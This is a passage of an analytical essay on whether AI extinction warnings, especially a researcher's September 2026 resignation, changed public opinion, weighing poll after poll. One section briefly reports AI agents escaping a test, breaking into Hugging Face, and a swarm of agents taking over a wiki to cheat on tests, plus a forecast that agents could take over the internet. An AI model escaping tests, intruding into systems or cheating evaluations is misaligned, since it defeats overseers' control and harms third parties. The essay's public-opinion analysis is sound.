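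The same method would work for AI. Someone who puts the risk at 40% could choose between €10 for reading eight reasons to expect safe AI and €7 for reading eight warnings. If many worried people chose the warnings despite the lower payment, their reading habits would be weak evidence of how warnings affect other people.

### Encountering AI and worrying about it

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people with more exposure to AI saw slightly less risk in it. If reading about AI generally made people worry, they should have seen more. The paper used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults and measured exposure by averaging two answers: how often people encountered AI systems, and how often they came across news or stories about AI. The correlation between exposure and perceived risk was −0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of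 the variation in perceived risk. People with more exposure also trusted AI considerably more.

The average combines using a chatbot with reading about one. Encounters with AI systems could have a correlation of −0.25 with perceived risk and news a correlation of +0.05, and the combined figure would still be about −0.11. The survey also didn't distinguish an article about extinction from one about a new phone. The direction of causation is unknown. Using AI may reassure people, or people who distrust it may avoid using it.

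Few people encountered AI often in mid-2023, when the average exposure score was 1.38 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). More than a billion people now use AI, so regular users are no longer mostly enthusiasts. The correlation between exposure and views may therefore have changed, even if neither using AI nor following news about it affects anyone's views.

A more informative study would record which AI articles people open over several months and ask for their risk estimates before, during and after. Researchers would need to separate warnings, reassuring articles and ordinary technology news. They would also need to record the headlines people saw but ignored, to tell whether someone chose a warning over other stories or saw only warnings.

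### Does demand for doom make it less likely?

Some sceptics think the popularity of AI warnings shows more about readers than about AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Because civilisation has survived, the essay concludes that demand for such apocalypses is much greater than the supply.

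The essay's own historical examples suggest that people don't always want a technological apocalypse. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals feared that industrial civilisation would end when coal ran out, but the public took almost no interest. According to the essay, the first such fear to become popular was that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation, and it spread right after the First World War. People had just seen what industrial weapons could do, so they were responding at least partly to evidence.

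Even a strong appetite for doom wouldn't show that a particular forecast is false. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of becoming popular whether or not it is true. Its popularity is then no evidence either way, so a reader who gave it a 2% chance of being true should still give it 2% after learning that millions of people have read it. The essay accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the general pattern.

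Past false alarms are a reason to start with a lower estimate of risk, particularly for disasters that people could survive and record. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record that a prediction was correct. Some predictions may also have been wrong because people acted on the warnings. After the First World War, fear of future wars helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the number of warships but did not prevent another world war.

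The appetite for doom affects how much weight a reader should give to the number of warnings she sees. If editors and algorithms favor gloomy stories, she will see more warnings than a fair sample of expert opinion would contain. Fifty articles about one interview with Geoffrey Hinton give her only one expert's opinion, and she may never see an interview with an expert who is unconcerned.

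## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and public opinion

In September 2026, warnings about human extinction reached many people who would never have looked for them. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure is probably a count of views, which includes some people several times. Within a week, pollsters were asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity.

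### Who gave the 10% figure

The Irish Times reported that a "whistleblower" from Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 at more than 10%. This combines statements by two people. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend and did not resign. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as putting the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", which extends to about 2036.

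Hubinger didn't say how he would spread the 10% risk over ten years. If it were spread evenly, the risk would be about 4% by the 2030 football World Cup, the date The Irish Times used. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon could put much of the risk before 2030.

The short version of the forecast also left out its conditions. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Hubinger later called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". Estimates this high weren't new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton had estimated 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly"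 a year earlier.

### What company heads said and did

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, on the same terms as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

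Other executives were dismissive. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference that Coxon's comments were untrue. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". He later offered to help with Amodei's proposals.

Coxon's resignation probably explains the timing of these statements better than their content. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a slowdown in June and that Altman had raised the idea in late July. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI research.

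Some costly action followed the warnings. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, and that major companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on safety reviews. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety, according to *It can take over the internet* (Zee News, 2026). But Nolan had already reported on 9 September that the sale was slipping towards 2027, so safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

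### The question that YouGov repeated

The polling firm YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". These are the shares who said they were very or somewhat concerned:

| Date of poll | Concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

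YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 people in April 2023 and 1,989 in November. MarketingProfs published the 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reported both 2025 figures. Small differences between these polls may mean little, because the April 2023 question was the last of three and the June 2025 question was part of a longer survey.

Two of the best-known earlier warnings came in May 2023, between the first two polls. Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Concern was slightly lower that November than in April, and by the end of 2024 it had fallen by ten points. It might have fallen further without the warnings, but they did not produce a lasting rise.

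When YouGov asked the question again in September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44% (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). If liberals are a quarter of adults and conservatives a third, these changes alone would raise the national figure by about four points. A ten-point rise among everyone else would roughly double that increase, and a ten-point fall would roughly cancel it.

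The change among liberals is far too large to be chance, but it could have happened at any time over more than three years. Politics could explain it without Coxon. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) describes a survey that has asked 11 new people every day since April 2024 whether they support further AI development. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and Congress. Jones suggests that people may trust a powerful new technology more when their own party is in charge. Liberals had a reason to become more worried about a technology that President Trump was promoting.

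Average support was also falling well before September. On a scale from −3 to +3, it was 0.99 in the survey's first 30 days and 0.46 in the 30 days to the end of May 2026. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by nearly one point a year.

The closest polls before and after the warnings, both by Reuters and Ipsos, asked about AI's effect on society rather than extinction. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents called that effect negative in the four days to 20 September, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points. The data are therefore compatible with no change or with a rise of more than six points.

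### Polls that do not make a trend

Other pollsters asked about the end of humanity in such different ways that their results can't be compared. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". From 13 to 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 US adults about the same danger. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

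The apparent change over the year depends on whether the 26% in Politico's poll who saw a moderate risk are counted, since someone can see a moderate risk of an outcome without thinking it likely. Including them gives a total of 63%, an apparent rise of ten points, while leaving them out gives 37%, an apparent fall of 16 points. In May and June 2026, between Politico's poll and the one a year earlier, a poll of 3,008 registered voters found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It is hard to believe that the share fell from 53% to 27% and then rose to 63%.

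Some respondents may agree with almost any statement about powerful AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

The poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago, also measured opinion at a single point in time. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in late September, after the warnings, 64% chose "too fast" and 27% thought the pace about right. Without an earlier answer to the same question, these figures can't show whether opinion changed.

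These snapshots are still useful for comparing people who answered the same question at the same time. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk. As with *The Day After*, people who shared a fear drew different conclusions from it. The two groups differed more on pausing AI development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted.

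Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says that 55–65% of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk, and that 45–51% supported a pause. Worry in the United States was therefore not unusual, even though Coxon, Hubinger and their employer received the most news coverage there.

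There is much less information about what ordinary people did. Jain reports that before the warnings only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Repeating that question would measure the political effect better than asking again about worry. Steinberg's Chicago newspaper column, *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, mentions one neighbour who was storing freeze-dried food, but nobody appears to have published figures on petitions, calls to politicians or people who stopped using AI.

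### What else was happening

Even a sudden rise in concern after 8 September wouldn't prove that the warnings caused it. In July OpenAI had admitted that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon reported break-ins by its own models. On the weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to help them cheat in tests, as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. On the day he resigned, OpenAI briefed journalists about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models.

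Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, while Trump opposed any slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Many Americans were already worried about AI in daily life, and in June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) had found that this concern was still growing, particularly among the young.

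The date when opinion turns can also be a misleading guide to the cause. Jones places the turning point in support for AI at 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days. The AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027* about two weeks earlier, but the scenario's visitors could hardly have reversed a national trend by themselves. There were almost a million of them in its first weeks, which is less than half a percent of US adults even if all of them were American.

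The effects of forecasts and events are also hard to separate because the events helped produce the forecasts. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Amodei used it to argue that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone who became afraid after hearing Amodei may have been responding to his forecast, to the attack he described, or to the forecast only because the attack had made it believable. Researchers can still ask how much more worried people became than they would have been if they had heard about the attack without any mention of extinction.

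### Evidence that would separate the causes

Daily data could at least help separate the effect of OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in in July from that of the warnings in September. If concern jumped after the disclosure and stayed level after Coxon's posts, the warnings would be an unlikely cause. Jones's survey runs every day, but its published analysis stops at the end of May, and 11 people a day are too few to detect a modest change. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, a comparison of one month with the next has a margin of error of about 0.26 points. To be detectable, the warnings would have had to lower support by as much as it was already falling every three months. Surveying 110 people a day would reduce the margin to about 0.08 points and cost around $44 a day at Jones's current rates.

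To separate the effects of events that happened around the same time, such as Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's announcement about mathematics, researchers need to know which respondents had heard about each one. Surveying more people wouldn't provide that information. Researchers could also re-interview people who had answered the same questions before the summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a suitable existing group, a national panel in which 93% of those who took a survey in February and March took another in June and July.

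Suppose a new survey round showed that concern had risen by 2 points among people who had heard of neither the break-in nor the warnings, by 6 among those who had heard only of the break-in, and by 11 among those who had heard of both. The warnings would then explain at most about 5 points of the last group's rise, because people who hear of both follow AI news more closely and may have been growing worried faster anyway. Worried people may also be better at remembering a warning, so it would help to have asked respondents about their news habits beforehand.

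In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The other 31% probably differ from them in many ways, including their interest in politics, so they are a poor comparison group.

An experiment would avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about Hubinger's estimate, the break-in, both or neither. But so many Americans already knew about both that the experiment would probably understate the original effect. The closest existing evidence comes from the Engagious focus groups, where the Hugging Face story seemed more persuasive than executives' warnings, though the scripts also differed in other ways.

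### Whether the numbers distract or sell

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction lets companies avoid addressing the harm they already do, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Research on public opinion gives little support to the claim that such talk is a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. In the AP-NORC poll, roughly eight in ten Americans considered it very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. But neither result shows what Congress would have discussed in September if Coxon had resigned quietly.

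Some also suspect that the warnings were advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and warning that a product might end the world can make it sound powerful. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

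Coxon's behaviour is evidence against this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. Lennard also acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the following days, though the fall may have had other causes and doesn't show how the warnings affected investment in the long run. Giving up the shares makes Coxon a more credible witness to what he and his colleagues believe, but it doesn't make their beliefs more accurate. It also doesn't show what motivates executives, who could sincerely fear extinction and also prefer a slowdown they help to design.

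The science writer Philip Ball makes a criticism that applies even if everyone was sincere. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects that journalists hardly asked where the numbers came from, because they assumed that the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The presenter could instead have asked what would have to happen for everyone to die, and which of those steps Hinton thought most doubtful.

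### Whether guesses pass for knowledge

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and author of a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that forecasts are guesses rather than facts. She pointed out that published estimates of AI catastrophe range from 0.38% to over 30%, and concluded that we can learn little about the world from them. The experiments with percentages and odds showed that even one person's estimate can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

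Such wide disagreement is a good reason not to treat any one number as knowledge, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Even their estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean an expected 30 million deaths.

Ordinary readers may also read more confidence into a number than its author intended. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety giving a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. People may also react more strongly because the danger is new. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, an article by Broad and Metz, James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. He may be right about the psychology,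 but an unfamiliar danger can still be large.

These are stronger arguments for publishing the number properly than for withholding it. Hubinger gave a ten-year period, described the figure as his personal view, and soon explained that he did not mean current models. The Irish Times left out the period and his name. People will repeat the number without its explanation, so the sentence that states it needs to be clear on its own and include the date and the kind of AI it assumes.

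### Fear, power and violence

Véliz also believes that panic over forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to those who promise safety. One AP-NORC respondent, a truck driver who mentioned the *Terminator* films, did say there was nothing he could do to control AI. But the September polls show little sign that the public wanted to hand power to AI companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good. Politicians hadn't gained much trust either, with 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusting neither party to handle AI better than the other.

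Critics who fear violence cite the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. It happened five months before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted it, though earlier forecasts could have. Some readers may take a forecast from inside a company as a threat. Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes Hubinger's statement that way. Newport objects to the company's conduct, but someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone could come to see violence as self-defence.

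Opinion research can't settle how serious the danger is that a warning will lead readers to violence. Suppose 100 million people read a warning, and it raises the chance that a reader attacks someone from 1 in 100 million to 5 in 100 million. That would mean four more attacks, but a survey experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly not detect the increase. A single attack is also weak evidence that warnings cause violence, since the attacker might have found another cause. The possibility of violence is a reason to avoid presenting individuals as murderers and to tell frightened readers what they can lawfully do. It is a weaker reason for silence, because a company that hid its staff's fears could provoke more anger when someone revealed them.

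### What the public is owed

The case for publishing rests mainly on who bears the risk. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Nolan notes that both companies will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before selling shares. It would be odd if investors had a right to this information but people who could lose their lives did not. Véliz's own comparison with the bankers of 2008 supports this. She says that the people who bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions, and they can hardly object to a risk they haven't been told about.

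The public deserves an accurate account of what insiders think, which a few vivid statements may not provide. Coxon and Hubinger chose to speak, and colleagues who consider the danger remote had less reason to. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but an anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence. Delangue's jibe about the air-conditioning engineer is unfair to Hubinger, whose job is to study this risk. Still, expertise in building or testing AI doesn't make someone good at estimating the probability of extinction.

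Warnings with dates also affect how people receive later ones. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* attributes its author's scepticism about AI to growing up with predictions of nuclear war and then climate catastrophe, although he is starting to change his mind. Many people will remember September's forecast as "by 2030" and may consider it disproved in 2031, when more than five of Hubinger's ten years will remain.

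Even survival until 2036 would be weak evidence against him. Suppose a reader thinks an expert who puts the risk of extinction by then at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% are equally likely to be right. The expert gave survival a 90% chance and the sceptic 99.9%, so if humanity survives, the reader's confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to about 53%.
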